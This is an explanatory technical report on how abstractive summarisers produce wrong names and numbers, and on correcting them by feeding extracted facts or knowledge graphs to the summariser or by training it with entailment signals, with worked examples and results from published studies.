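# Correcting wrong entities in machine-written summaries: adding facts to the input or editing the output

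## Wrong names and numbers in summaries, and two places to treat them

Automatic summarisation condenses a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. Extractive systems copy sentences from the document, while abstractive systems write new ones. An abstractive summary can therefore read smoothly and still give the wrong person, place, date or number.

Researchers have tried to correct wrong names and numbers in two places, the summariser's input and its output. Fact-input methods give the summariser facts extracted from the document or train it with a signal about whether its sentences follow from the document. Post-edit methods leave the summariser unchanged and either rewrite a finished draft or choose among several.

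*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a wrong number in a machine-written summary of a short news item from China. In the source sentence, police have identified "12 victims including 8 killed and 4 injured", all of them students at a high school in the city of Ruzhou. The draft summary reads "12 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting". A corrector, a model that takes the source and a draft and returns a corrected summary, changed the 12 to 8. It left "shooting" in place, although the source sentence contains nothing about how the students died.

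### How a summariser writes a sentence

A summariser handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the design used in most early research, a network called the encoder turns each source token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The "12" before "victims" and the "8" before "killed" therefore get different vectors. A second network, the decoder, then produces the summary one token at a time.

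A mechanism called attention connects the two networks. Before generating each token, the decoder compares its current state with every source vector, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the source vectors in those proportions. For the first number in the Ruzhou summary, the weights might be 0.45 on "12", 0.35 on "8" and the rest spread over other words. Attention does not guarantee that the number that belongs with "killed" gets the largest weight.

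From this mixture and the tokens already written, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole summary y, given a source x, is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Finding the summary with the highest product would mean checking every possible sequence of tokens, so systems search approximately. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial summaries at each step and drops the rest. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a beam of two starts with "12" at 0.5 and "8" at 0.4. The next token is "killed", with probability 0.7 after "12" and 0.8 after "8". The products are 0.35 for "12 killed" and 0.32 for "8 killed", so the beam keeps both but ranks the wrong one, "12 killed", first. If that order holds to the end, the system outputs the wrong summary and ranks the right one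 second. Methods that choose among several drafts depend on these lower-ranked candidates.

The Ruzhou draft came from a pointer-generator, a summariser that can copy words from the source as well as pick them from its vocabulary. Copying makes invented numbers less likely, but the summariser can still use a number from the source in the wrong role. The 12 in the draft does appear in the source, but the draft attaches it to the wrong verb.

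Most large language models have no separate encoder. The document and an instruction start a single sequence, which the model continues. Attention and token-by-token generation work in essentially the same way as in models with a separate encoder.

A probable summary need not be correct because of how the model is trained. Standard training adjusts the network to make human-written reference summaries as probable as possible. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, write out the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the sum of −log p(token | earlier tokens, source) over all tokens of the reference. This loss weights every token equally. Suppose the reference begins "8 killed". A model that gives "8" a probability of 0.4 incurs a loss of 0.92 on that token. It incurs the same loss on "killed" if it gives that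 word a probability of 0.4 because "dead" is also likely, even though a wrong death toll would make the summary false and a synonym would not.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that word-level likelihood does not necessarily reward a model for staying with its source. The decoder also learns which words tend to follow others, regardless of the document. Dong and colleagues describe the result as a balance between the source, which supplies the facts, and these learned word patterns, which supply the fluency. "Shooting" may well have entered the Ruzhou draft this way, since it often follows "school" in news reports.

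### Kinds of error, and two standards of correctness

*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the early work, distinguishes intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. "12 killed" is an intrinsic error because the source gives 8, while "shooting" is extrinsic.

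Other studies define the two classes differently, so their counts do not match exactly. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside. In one of their examples, a summary calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he had held it, and they class the error as intrinsic. Under the contradiction test it would probably be extrinsic, since the article names Boris Johnson as the current mayor but does not rule out an earlier term for Khan. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with human error labels, counts an error as extrinsic only if the statement is also untrue.

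A summary is faithful if the source document supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. One system correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of the article about the London election, but the article never mentions the year, so the addition is factual but unfaithful. A summary that repeats a wrong figure from an article is faithful but not factual. A method that compares a summary only with its source can test only faithfulness, which makes true details from outside the source hard to judge.

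### The news collections behind most experiments

CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the story highlights that accompanied them. Dong and colleagues count about 287,000 training articles, which average roughly 650 to 760 words and have summaries of around 50 words. Much of the summaries' wording comes straight from the articles.

XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary of about 23 words. The Ruzhou item comes from a third collection, Gigaword, where sources are about 31 words long and summaries about 8.

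The makers of XSum cut the introductory sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary, which encourages extrinsic errors. Journalists often give a full name or a place in that sentence and do not repeat it, so the reference contains entities that no reader could recover from the remaining text. A summariser trained on such pairs learns to supply names that are not in the source. Nan and colleagues found that 96.6% of the named entities in CNN/DailyMail's test references also appear in the source, compared with 79.3% in XSum's.

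An experiment in the same paper supports that explanation. The researchers removed reference sentences with unmatched entities, which eliminated about a third of the XSum pairs, and retrained BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. The share of entities in its summaries that had a match in the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%. They tested on articles that had passed the same filter, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform on the rest of XSum.

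### What the scores measure

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference for the Ruzhou item were the corrected version, "8 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting". The faulty draft gets the number of dead wrong, but it would still score 0.89 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, because it shares eight of its nine words with the reference, and 0.88 on ROUGE-2, because it shares seven of its eight word pairs.

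Entity precision is the percentage of named entities in a summary that also occur in the source. Nan and colleagues give the example of a generated sentence about coffee drinkers in Italy, the Netherlands and the UK, written from an article that never mentions the UK. Two of the three entities match, so the score is 67%. They leave out dates, times and numerals because their written forms vary too much for reliable matching. The Ruzhou draft therefore has one entity, central China, or three if the numbers 12 and 4 are counted. All three occur in the source, so the draft scores 100% either way. Entity precision detects entities that don't occur in the source, but not source entities used in the wrong role.

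Question-answering scores come closer to measuring whether an entity plays the right role. One model generates questions from the summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average overlap between the paired answers. For the Ruzhou draft, "How many people were killed?" gets 12 from the summary and 8 from the source, so the overlap is 0. "How many were injured?" gets 4 from both, so the overlap is 1. If a question about the place also scores 1, the average is 0.67.

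Entailment scores come from classifiers that estimate the probability that one text implies another. The classifier compares each summary sentence with every source sentence. A common procedure keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages these values. If the highest values for a two-sentence summary are 0.85 and 0.25, the summary scores 0.55. These classifiers are usually trained on short pairs of sentences, and Huang and colleagues report that they work poorly for judging summaries without adaptation.

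FactCC is a classifier that checks whether a summary sentence agrees with its source. It was trained on automatically altered sentences from news articles. Paraphrases were labeled as agreeing with the source, and negated sentences and sentences with swapped entities as disagreeing. The classifier passes or fails each summary sentence, and a system's score is the percentage that pass, so three sentences out of four give 75. Changing "8 killed" to "12 killed" is the kind of alteration FactCC was trained on. It has more difficulty with kinds of errors that its training data didn't simulate.

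### The two families

The division into fact-input and post-edit methods is descriptive. Huang and colleagues sort the early systems into fact-encode, textual-entailment, post-editing and "other" methods.

Fact-encode methods usually begin with triples, which are facts in the form (subject, relation, object). A program might extract (8 students, were, killed) and (4 students, were, injured) from the Ruzhou sentence. FTSum, an early system, joins these facts together and passes them through a separate encoder, so that the decoder can attend to both the facts and the article. FASum links them into a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes stand for the entities and relations, and feeds a numerical representation of the graph into the summariser. Both are based on the idea that intrinsic errors arise when a model mixes up parts of different facts, as with the 12 and the 8.

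Textual-entailment methods change how the summariser is trained. The summariser may learn to predict entailment alongside its main task, or receive a reward for summaries that the source entails. Both count as fact-input methods here because they change the summariser itself.

Correctors edit the draft. Some blank out the entities and pick replacements from the source, as with the Ruzhou draft, while others rewrite the whole summary. Reranking takes several drafts from the summariser, often the contents of its beam, scores each for consistency with the source and keeps the best. In the invented beam above, a reranker with a sound score would have picked "8 killed".

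| Method | What it changes | Family | Class in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts or a knowledge graph | The summariser's input, and usually its design | Fact-input | Fact-encode |
| Entailment signal | The summariser's training | Fact-input | Textual-entailment |
| Corrector | The finished draft | Post-edit | Post-editing |
| Reranking by entailment | The choice among finished drafts | Post-edit | None; the entailment score appears among the metrics |

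Where reranking belongs is debatable. Dong and colleagues mention it together with entailment training because both use the same kind of classifier. This report groups methods by when they intervene, so it places reranking with methods that correct the output, since a reranker works only on finished drafts and leaves the summariser unchanged. A few methods don't fit neatly into either family. One steers generation without retraining by letting the decoder stop only after it has included certain important entities.

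A similar division exists in current work on large language models. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) separates prevention, which changes the data or the training, from mitigation, which improves or trims output after generation. A study can fall under both.

Gains from the two methods are also hard to compare because they are measured differently. Adding facts to the input produces a new summariser, so researchers compare two systems that write different summaries of the same articles. Any gain may come from the added facts, but also from extra parameters or a different training run. A corrector edits an existing draft, so every difference between the draft and the edited version comes from the corrector.

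### How often summaries go wrong

For years, papers on the subject opened with an estimate of how many machine-written summaries contain factual errors. Huang and colleagues put the share at up to 30%, Dong and colleagues at 8% to 30%, and Nan and colleagues at about 30%. All three took the estimate from studies published between 2018 and 2020, so it describes the summarisers of those years. Even then, the rate depended heavily on the material. Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 XSum articles, and more than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support.

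*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides human labels for recent models. Two annotators judged 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They found 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful, 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 32% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Across all models, about 15% were unfaithful. Most of the unfaithful sentences were fabrications, and only a small share contradicted the source outright.

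These percentages are far lower than the old 30%, but they are shares of sentences rather than summaries. The summaries in the study average about five sentences. If errors were independent, a rate of 6% per sentence would leave at least one error in about 27% of five-sentence summaries, and a rate of 3% in about 14%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both estimates. The documents are also harder than usual, because they come from *FaithBench*, which uses articles that automatic error detectors disagreed on. Some of the passages were written to trick a model into confusing two people.

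The definition of an error matters as much as the unit. Ding and colleagues put sentences that are supported only with outside knowledge in a separate category, such as one that explains a green jacket as a win at the Masters golf tournament. These made up about 9% of the total. Annotators placed 16% of GPT-5's sentences in this or a similar unsettled category and marked 6% as plain errors. A strict test of faithfulness would count most of the unsettled sentences as extrinsic errors.

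Automatic judges make it possible to cover more models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, built FaithJudge, a language model that is given human-annotated summaries of an article before it assesses a new summary of the same article. Its balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* was 84% against the human labels, and it missed errors more often than it raised false alarms. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates per response of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.85% for GPT-4o and 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. These rates combine summaries with answers to questions and texts written from structured data, so they are only a rough guide to summarisation.

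Human annotators also miss errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries that people had marked as faithful but in which all five language-model judges flagged at least one sentence. An annotator rechecked 78 such sentences against the source and confirmed 61 as errors. Published error rates may therefore be somewhat too low.

In the newest comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) collected ratings rather than error rates. People graded summaries by humans and by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a five-point scale. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers say that checking tools now detect coarse errors such as a swapped entity, but often miss shifted quantities and reversed causes.

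A corrector achieves less when fewer summaries are wrong to begin with. Suppose it repairs a quarter of the wrong summaries and spoils one in a hundred of the right ones. If 30 out of 100 summaries are wrong, it repairs 7.5 on average and spoils 0.7, for a net gain of 6.8. If only 6 are wrong, it repairs 1.5 and spoils 0.94, for a net gain of 0.56.

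## Experiments that give the summariser facts extracted from the source

FTSum, one of the first systems designed for faithful summaries, gives the summariser a list of extracted facts alongside the source. Cao, Wei and colleagues tested it in *Faithful to the Original* (2017) on Gigaword, where the source is a single news sentence and the summary is a headline.

### Facts as a second text

Cao and colleagues found the facts with open information extraction (OpenIE), which pulls triples out of text without a fixed list of relations. They joined the parts of each triple into a short phrase. A single relation can produce more than 50 overlapping triples, so they dropped any triple whose words all appeared in another. From "I saw a cat sitting on the desk", they kept "I saw cat sitting on desk" and dropped "I saw cat".

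The extractor returned nothing for about 15% of the sentences, so the researchers added phrases from a dependency parser, a program that identifies the subject and object of each verb. For one market report, the parser supplied "taiwan share prices opened lower tuesday" and "dealers said". This still left 4% of the sentences with no facts. The average sentence was 31 words long and had 2.7 facts totalling 18 words.

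At each step FTSum's decoder obtains two vectors from its two encoders, c_x from the sentence and c_r from the facts. A small network called a gate mixes them:

c = g × c_x + (1 − g) × c_r

With g at 0.4, the mixture takes 40% from the sentence and 60% from the facts. The average g started above 0.5 and settled at 0.415 during training, so the system ended up giving slightly more weight to the facts than to the sentence.

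One source sentence reports that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims was postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a scheme to return refugees. Without the extracted facts, the summariser wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia", which wrongly has the Muslims being postponed instead of their repatriation, and the agency pulling out of Bosnia instead of the scheme. With them, FTSum wrote "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed".

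Cao and colleagues checked summaries of 100 test sentences by hand. They judged 27 summaries false when the summariser worked without the extracted facts and 6 when it had them, while the number too incomplete to judge rose from 5 to 7. Adding the facts also raised ROUGE-1 from 34.23 to 37.27. The drop in errors is too large to be chance, but the researchers did the judging themselves, and the summariser was a small recurrent network that made many mistakes without the facts.

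The string of facts has a weakness, however, because the encoder resets its state to zero at each separator between facts. This keeps the facts distinct, but it also means that the vectors for one fact contain no information from the others. If "Bale scored two goals" and "Bale plays for Real Madrid" are 40 facts apart, nothing in the string marks the two Bales as the same person. In their survey, Huang and colleagues also criticise FTSum for having trouble capturing how entities in different facts relate. This hardly matters for a sentence with two or three facts, but a full news article can yield more than a hundred.

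### From a string to a graph

FASum gives the summariser a knowledge graph instead of a string. In *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020) ran an OpenIE tool over whole articles and extracted an average of 165.4 triples per article in CNN/DailyMail and 84.5 in XSum.

The next step turns the triples into a graph. Many knowledge graphs treat a relation as a label on the line between two entities. FASum makes the relation a node of its own and links it to the subject on one side and the object on the other. Suppose an article contains two sentences: "Gareth Bale of Real Madrid scored two goals" and "Cristiano Ronaldo of Real Madrid scored five goals". An extractor might return (Bale, plays for, Real Madrid), (Bale, scored, two goals), (Ronaldo, plays for, Real Madrid) and (Ronaldo, scored, five goals). Together they form a chain:

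two goals – scored – Bale – plays for – Real Madrid – plays for – Ronaldo – scored – five goals

Each node starts with a vector computed from its own words. A graph attention layer then updates every node with a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors, using learned weights. FASum has two such layers, so information can travel two links. The Bale node receives information from "two goals" and "Real Madrid", which are both two links away, but not from "five goals", which is six links away. The graph should therefore make the summariser less likely to write that Bale scored five.

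This works only if the two "scored" nodes stay separate. If a program merged nodes with the same text, "five goals" would be two links from Bale, and the graph would make the confusion it is meant to prevent more likely. The published description of FASum does not specify how the system treats repeated relations.

Finally, the decoder attends to the nodes as well as to the article. Let s_i be the decoder's vector at position i of the summary and e_j the final vector of node j. The attention works in the same way as for the article. The product of the two vectors is the score β_ij, which gives the weight α_ij and then the mixture u_i:

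β_ij = s_i · e_j

α_ij = exp(β_ij) / Σ_k exp(β_ik)

u_i = Σ_j α_ij e_j

Suppose the decoder has just written "Bale scored" and, to keep the sum short, only the two goal nodes receive any weight. If "two goals" has a score of 2 and "five goals" a score of 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The mixture u_i then gives more weight to the right number, but the decoder combines it with what it takes from the article, so it could still write the wrong one.

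The footballers come from a real test article. The version of FASum without a graph generated a summary in which Bale "scored five and assisted another in an impressive win in Israel". In the summary generated with the graph, Bale scored two goals and Ronaldo scored five. That summary also had Bale helping his side to a 9-1 win, which probably merges two matches, because Bale's two goals came in Wales's win in Israel and 9-1 was the score of Real Madrid's game against Granada.

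### Results with and without the graph

Zhu and colleagues removed the graph from FASum and compared the two versions on several measures.

| Measure | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC score, CNN/DailyMail | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| FactCC score, XSum | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | 41.03 | 40.53 |
| ROUGE-1, XSum | 31.44 | 30.28 |
| Relation matching rate, misses excluded, CNN/DailyMail | 53.8 | 65.0 |
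| Relation matching rate, misses included, CNN/DailyMail | 32.2 | 46.0 |
| Summaries that contradict the article according to an entailment classifier, CNN/DailyMail | 11.2% | 9.3% |
| Human rating of factual consistency, 1 to 3, CNN/DailyMail | 2.59 | 2.74 |
| Human rating of informativeness, 1 to 3, CNN/DailyMail | 2.30 | 2.42 |

The FactCC scores come from the researchers' own version of the classifier, which averages the probability of being correct over a summary's sentences. In a separate test on pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence, this classifier ranked 26.8% of the pairs the wrong way round, compared with 50% for random guessing. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of articles, but a classifier can also consistently score one system's style of writing higher. That makes the 0.9-point gain on XSum hard to interpret. The 2.8-point gain on CNN/DailyMail is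 more convincing because the human ratings also improved.

ROUGE fell on both collections, but the human raters found the summaries written with the graph more informative. The lower scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the summaries became less useful.

The relation matching rate is the researchers' own measure. They run the extractor on the summary and compare each triple with those from the article. A triple that also occurs in the article is a correct hit (C). A triple is a wrong hit (W) if the article has one with the same relation and either the same subject or the same object, but not both. Everything else is a miss (M). There are two versions:

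RMR₁ = 100 × C / (C + W)

RMR₂ = 100 × C / (C + W + M)

Suppose a summary of the two football sentences yields (Ronaldo, scored, five goals), (Bale, scored, five goals) and (Bale, celebrated, victory). The first is a correct hit, the second a wrong hit and the third a miss, so RMR₁ is 50 and RMR₂ is 33.3.

The measure is sensitive to wording. Huang and colleagues point out that "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" state the same fact but yield different triples, so the second would count as a miss if the article had the first. A true statement can also count as a wrong hit, for instance if the summary has "a brace" where the article has "two goals". This sensitivity probably favours FASum, because the same extractor supplies the triples for its input and for scoring its output. A system that repeats the phrasing of its input triples will match more of them, whether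 or not it makes fewer mistakes. The researchers checked for copying and found that FASum's share of new phrases was close to that of the human-written references, but they used XSum for this check and CNN/DailyMail for the relation matching test. Across summaries, the measure had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings.

Three crowd workers scored each summary in the human evaluation, which covered 100 articles. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports a significance test for FASum's lead over a pretrained system but not for its lead over the version without a graph.

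### A reward for getting relations right

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2020) introduced ASGARD, a system that combines a graph with a new training signal. The graph merges all mentions of an entity into one node. In an article about the mayor of Bridgeport, for example, "John M. Fabrizi" and "he" become a single node, which brings together facts from distant sentences. One version also builds a separate graph for each paragraph to follow changes of topic.

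The training signal comes from a cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise. A program extracts triples from the human-written reference summary and deletes parts of them. "Federal Reserve increases interest rates" becomes "___ increases ___", with four possible answers: the right pair, the same pair in reverse order, and two pairs in which another phrase from the article replaces the subject or the object. A question-answering model uses the machine-written summary to assign a probability to each answer. The cloze reward is the average probability of the right answers. The researchers give it a weight of 0.05 and add it to a reward for ROUGE.

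During this stage, the summariser writes two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by taking the most probable word at every step. If the sampled summary gets the higher reward, training makes it more probable; otherwise, training makes it less probable. A summary that mixes up who did what to whom should get a lower reward, because it makes the right answers harder to find. However, the questions come from the reference summary rather than the article, so the reward measures agreement with what a human chose to write.

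Each addition raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail. The system scored 39.55 without a graph and 40.38 with one. Training with the ROUGE reward raised these scores to 41.37 and 43.10, and adding the cloze reward raised the graph version to 43.93.

In the human evaluation, three judges checked summaries of 100 *New York Times* articles for three types of error, and a summary counted as having a type of error if most of the judges found it. Subjects, objects or clauses were wrongly deleted or substituted in 22% of the summaries from the version without a graph and in 9% of ASGARD's. The share of summaries with facts taken out of context fell from 26% to 14%, but the share with content absent from the article rose from 9% to 23%.

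A graph should reduce substitutions, so that fall is expected. The rise in added content is harder to explain. The judges counted any content that wasn't in the article as an error, even if it was true, and by that standard 21% of the human-written summaries also had added content. For example, a human writer might say an event happened in Massachusetts when the article mentions only Boston. A reward built from such reference summaries may have trained ASGARD to do the same. The evaluation can't show whether the reward caused the rise, because the two systems differed in both the graph and the cloze reward.

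### Facts from outside the article

In *Mind The Facts*, Gunel, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took their facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They sampled 5 million entities and 25 million triples and represented them with TransE, which learns a vector for each entity and relation so that, in a true triple, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's. A program then links names in the article to Wikidata entries, and the summariser attends to the vectors of those entries as well as to the words.

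On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 33.35 to 33.80. The gain was larger, 0.85 points, on articles with more than 50 entities. The full system also used a different method for handling long texts, but without that method ROUGE-1 on the whole test set was still 33.74, which is most of the gain.

The researchers checked facts only in examples and did not compute a factual accuracy score. In one example, the original summariser called Steve McClaren "a leading candidate to replace Steve McClaren". Their system correctly named Paul Clement as the candidate, but it also called him "the former England boss", which they concede is too broad. They judged these statements by looking up Clement's career, which tests factuality rather than faithfulness to the source.

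### What an ablation can isolate

An ablation removes one component and keeps the training data and the rest of the design the same, so a difference in scores should come from that component. But removing a component often removes other parts of the model too. FASum's graph comes with a graph encoder and extra attention in the decoder, and a larger network might score better regardless of the facts it is given.

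As a control, Gunel and colleagues kept the extra layers but started the entity vectors at random values. ROUGE-1 was 33.05, slightly below the original summariser's 33.35, so the extra layers did not produce the gain by themselves. A similar control for FASum would give it the graph of a different article, but Zhu and colleagues report no such test.

An ablation also can't show which errors a graph prevented, because the versions with and without the graph write different summaries. The average rating can rise even if the graph introduces new mistakes. FASum's average human rating rose by 0.15 points over 100 articles, which could mean that fifteen summaries improved by one point and none got worse, or that twenty improved by one point and five got worse by one point.

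If a graph barely helps a summariser, graphs may be of little use, or this one may have contained too many extraction mistakes. *AFCS* (2026), a method for turning Wikipedia articles into training material, reports a check of 500 articles by its developers, in which 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct and the extractor captured 87.6% of the facts available. At that precision, a graph with 165 triples would still contain about 10 false ones. The extraction tools used in FASum and ASGARD were older and probably less accurate.

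Missing facts can also do harm. If the extractor finds Ronaldo's five goals but misses Bale's two, "five goals" is the only score in the graph when the decoder writes about Bale. Because attention weights must add up to 1, it may then receive more weight than it would in a complete graph. FTSum's gate offers some protection. Among the 100 development examples where it relied most on the sentence, 10 had no facts and nearly 60 had facts containing an unknown word. The gate has no such signal when a false triple is made of ordinary words.

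Correct facts can also be irrelevant. In *KATSum*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) criticise FASum for giving the summariser unrelated information, and they train a classifier to keep only triples that resemble those in reference summaries. On a third of CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 was 29.5 with all the triples and 31.7 with the filter. In a separate comparison, it was 26.7 without any graph and 31.8 with the full system. The paper claims that the method reduces factual errors but measures only ROUGE, so the filter's effect on wrong names and numbers is unknown.

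### Facts and entity lists for large language models

Extracted facts can go straight into a large language model's prompt, so the model needs no second encoder. Studies since 2024 have tried several forms of this. *Trustful LLMs* (2024) uses triples to choose what the model reads. It finds the most frequent subjects in an article and gives the model the sentences connected with them. Other systems list important phrases, mark entities in the text or have the model write a plan first.

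Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Key-Element-Informed sLLM Tuning for Document Summarization*, put markers around a document's most important sentence and its names, dates and other entities. They then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, to use the markers. Three English teachers rated summaries of 20 dialogues from 0 to 5, and the average faithfulness score rose from 3.93 to 4.12. GPT-3.5, a larger model, scored 4.74 without the markers, so switching to a stronger model helped much more than marking the entities.

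In *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization* (2024), Xu, Karim and colleagues left the language model unchanged. They trained a separate program to find key phrases in a document, then listed those phrases in the prompt. ROUGE-1 rose by an average of 4.1 points for Claude Instant and 2.2 for Mistral-7B. They measured faithfulness with AlignScore, an entailment score, which fell for Mistral on all four collections they tested. For Claude Instant, it rose on three and fell on the news collection.

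On the CNN/DailyMail articles in both studies, extra information about key content mostly lowered the automatic faithfulness scores. The GPT-3 summaries in the table come from an earlier study, in which the model extracted an article's main elements before writing the summary. Ryu and colleagues scored these summaries with UniEval, an automatic evaluator with a separate score for consistency.

| Study | Model | Addition | Score | Without | With |
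|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | Marked entities and key sentence | UniEval consistency | 0.933 | 0.923 |
| Ryu and colleagues | GPT-3 | Extracted elements | UniEval consistency | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Key phrases | AlignScore | 88.8 | 87.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Instant | Key phrases | AlignScore | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Falcon-40B | Key phrases | AlignScore | 67.7 | 75.0 |

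In the key-phrase experiment, only Falcon, which started with the lowest score, improved on these articles. Xu and colleagues found one reason for the losses. When a document denied something, Mistral sometimes used the phrase from the list and ignored the denial. A key phrase has no subject or verb, so it identifies a topic without stating what is true of it. A triple includes a subject and a relation, but an extractor that drops a "not" would cause the same error.

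They also gave Claude Instant lists containing phrases that occurred in the reference summary but not in the document. On news articles, ROUGE-1 rose from 42.0 to 50.0, while AlignScore fell from 82.3 to 78.8. On transcripts of city council meetings, AlignScore fell further, from 74.7 to 56.7. The model largely followed the list, so a mistake in the list is likely to appear in the summary.

A related danger is that a model told to include a birth date can invent one. *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (2024) describes SlotSum, a system that writes short descriptions of entities by producing a template with empty slots and then filling them with known facts. In one test, the summariser learned which kinds of fact a description needed. The FactCC score was 0.59 when the system filled the slots from its facts and 0.21 when the model predicted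 all the values itself.

The summariser can also extract the facts itself, in the form of a plan. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Phi-3.5-mini to write questions and answers about people, dates and places before summarising a story or television script. They also tried plans made of key events. Neither kind of plan significantly improved faithfulness. The summaries generally followed their plans, but the plans contained invented details as often as ordinary summaries did.

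The researchers then replaced the small model's plans with plans from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They evaluated summaries of five stories themselves and found that faithfulness improved by 6% and coverage of important events by 10%. Accurate facts helped, but they came from a model that could have written the whole summary.

Adding graphs to prompts has also raised scores, though not on measures of wrong entities. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, added a graph of each dialogue's meaning to the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, similarity to the reference summary rose from 66% to 76%. After fine-tuning, the graph raised it only from 75% to 76%, and Phi-3 and Mistral showed no comparable benefit. Like ROUGE, similarity to a reference is a poor test of whether a single name or number is correct.

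GPT-4o is the strongest model in this group of studies. *StrucSum* (2025) gives GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B a graph of the connections between a document's sentences, and reports better factual consistency scores, mostly from automatic measures. But the summaries are extractive, so there is little chance of attaching the wrong number to a verb.

None of these experiments shows that extracted facts reduce entity errors in abstractive summaries by a current frontier model, and any gain may well be smaller with such a model. The extractor in *AFCS* gets about 6% of its facts wrong, and annotators in the study by Ding and colleagues found errors in 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences. The two rates are only loosely comparable because the texts and units differ, but they suggest that a list of extracted facts may be no more reliable than the summary it is meant to improve.

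## Experiments that train the summariser with entailment signals

Some researchers have tried to reduce errors by changing how the summariser is trained, without adding anything to the input. Their methods assume that a source entails every faithful summary of it, meaning that if the source is true, the summary must be true too. Researchers can therefore use an entailment classifier during training to identify which summaries the model should imitate and which it should avoid.

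However, entailment does not measure whether a summary is useful. The Ruzhou sentence entails both "8 killed" and the vaguer "people died in china". A summariser could get a high entailment score by being vague or by copying the source word for word.

### Learning both tasks together

Given a sentence about France beating China in the women's team épée, a standard summariser produced "canada wins women 's epee team event". Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) suspect, in *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*, that the model confused the countries because it represents their names with similar vectors. They used entailment to train both the encoder and the decoder of a Gigaword summariser.

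One encoder read source sentences for the summariser and supplied vectors to a classifier that labelled pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. After every 100 batches of summaries, the researchers trained the encoder on 10 batches of entailment pairs. Because both tasks adjust the encoder, its vectors should retain distinctions that matter for entailment, such as which country won.

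For the decoder, they used reward-augmented maximum likelihood. Standard training makes only the reference summary more probable. This method spreads the target over several candidate summaries y, and gives more weight to those with a higher reward r:

q(y) = exp(r(y) / τ) / Σ exp(r(y′) / τ)

loss = −Σ q(y) log p(y | x)

The sums run over all candidates, and τ, which the researchers set to 0.85, controls how evenly the weight is spread. The reward is the lower of the candidate's and the reference's entailment scores.

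Suppose there are only three candidates, with invented entailment scores. The reference, "france beats china for women 's epee team gold", scores 0.95, "france wins women 's epee team event" scores 0.90 and the Canadian version scores 0.10. Their weights are then 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16. The loss is lowest when the summariser's probabilities match these weights, so training favours the second French summary over the Canadian one. Standard training gives all the weight to the reference. Setting τ to 0.2 would reduce the weight of the Canadian summary, which is wrong, from 0.16 to 0.01.

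The signal weakens when the reference is unsupported. If the reference scored 0.30, both French summaries would have a reward of 0.30, and the weights would be 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. In practice, the system creates its candidates by randomly changing words in the reference.

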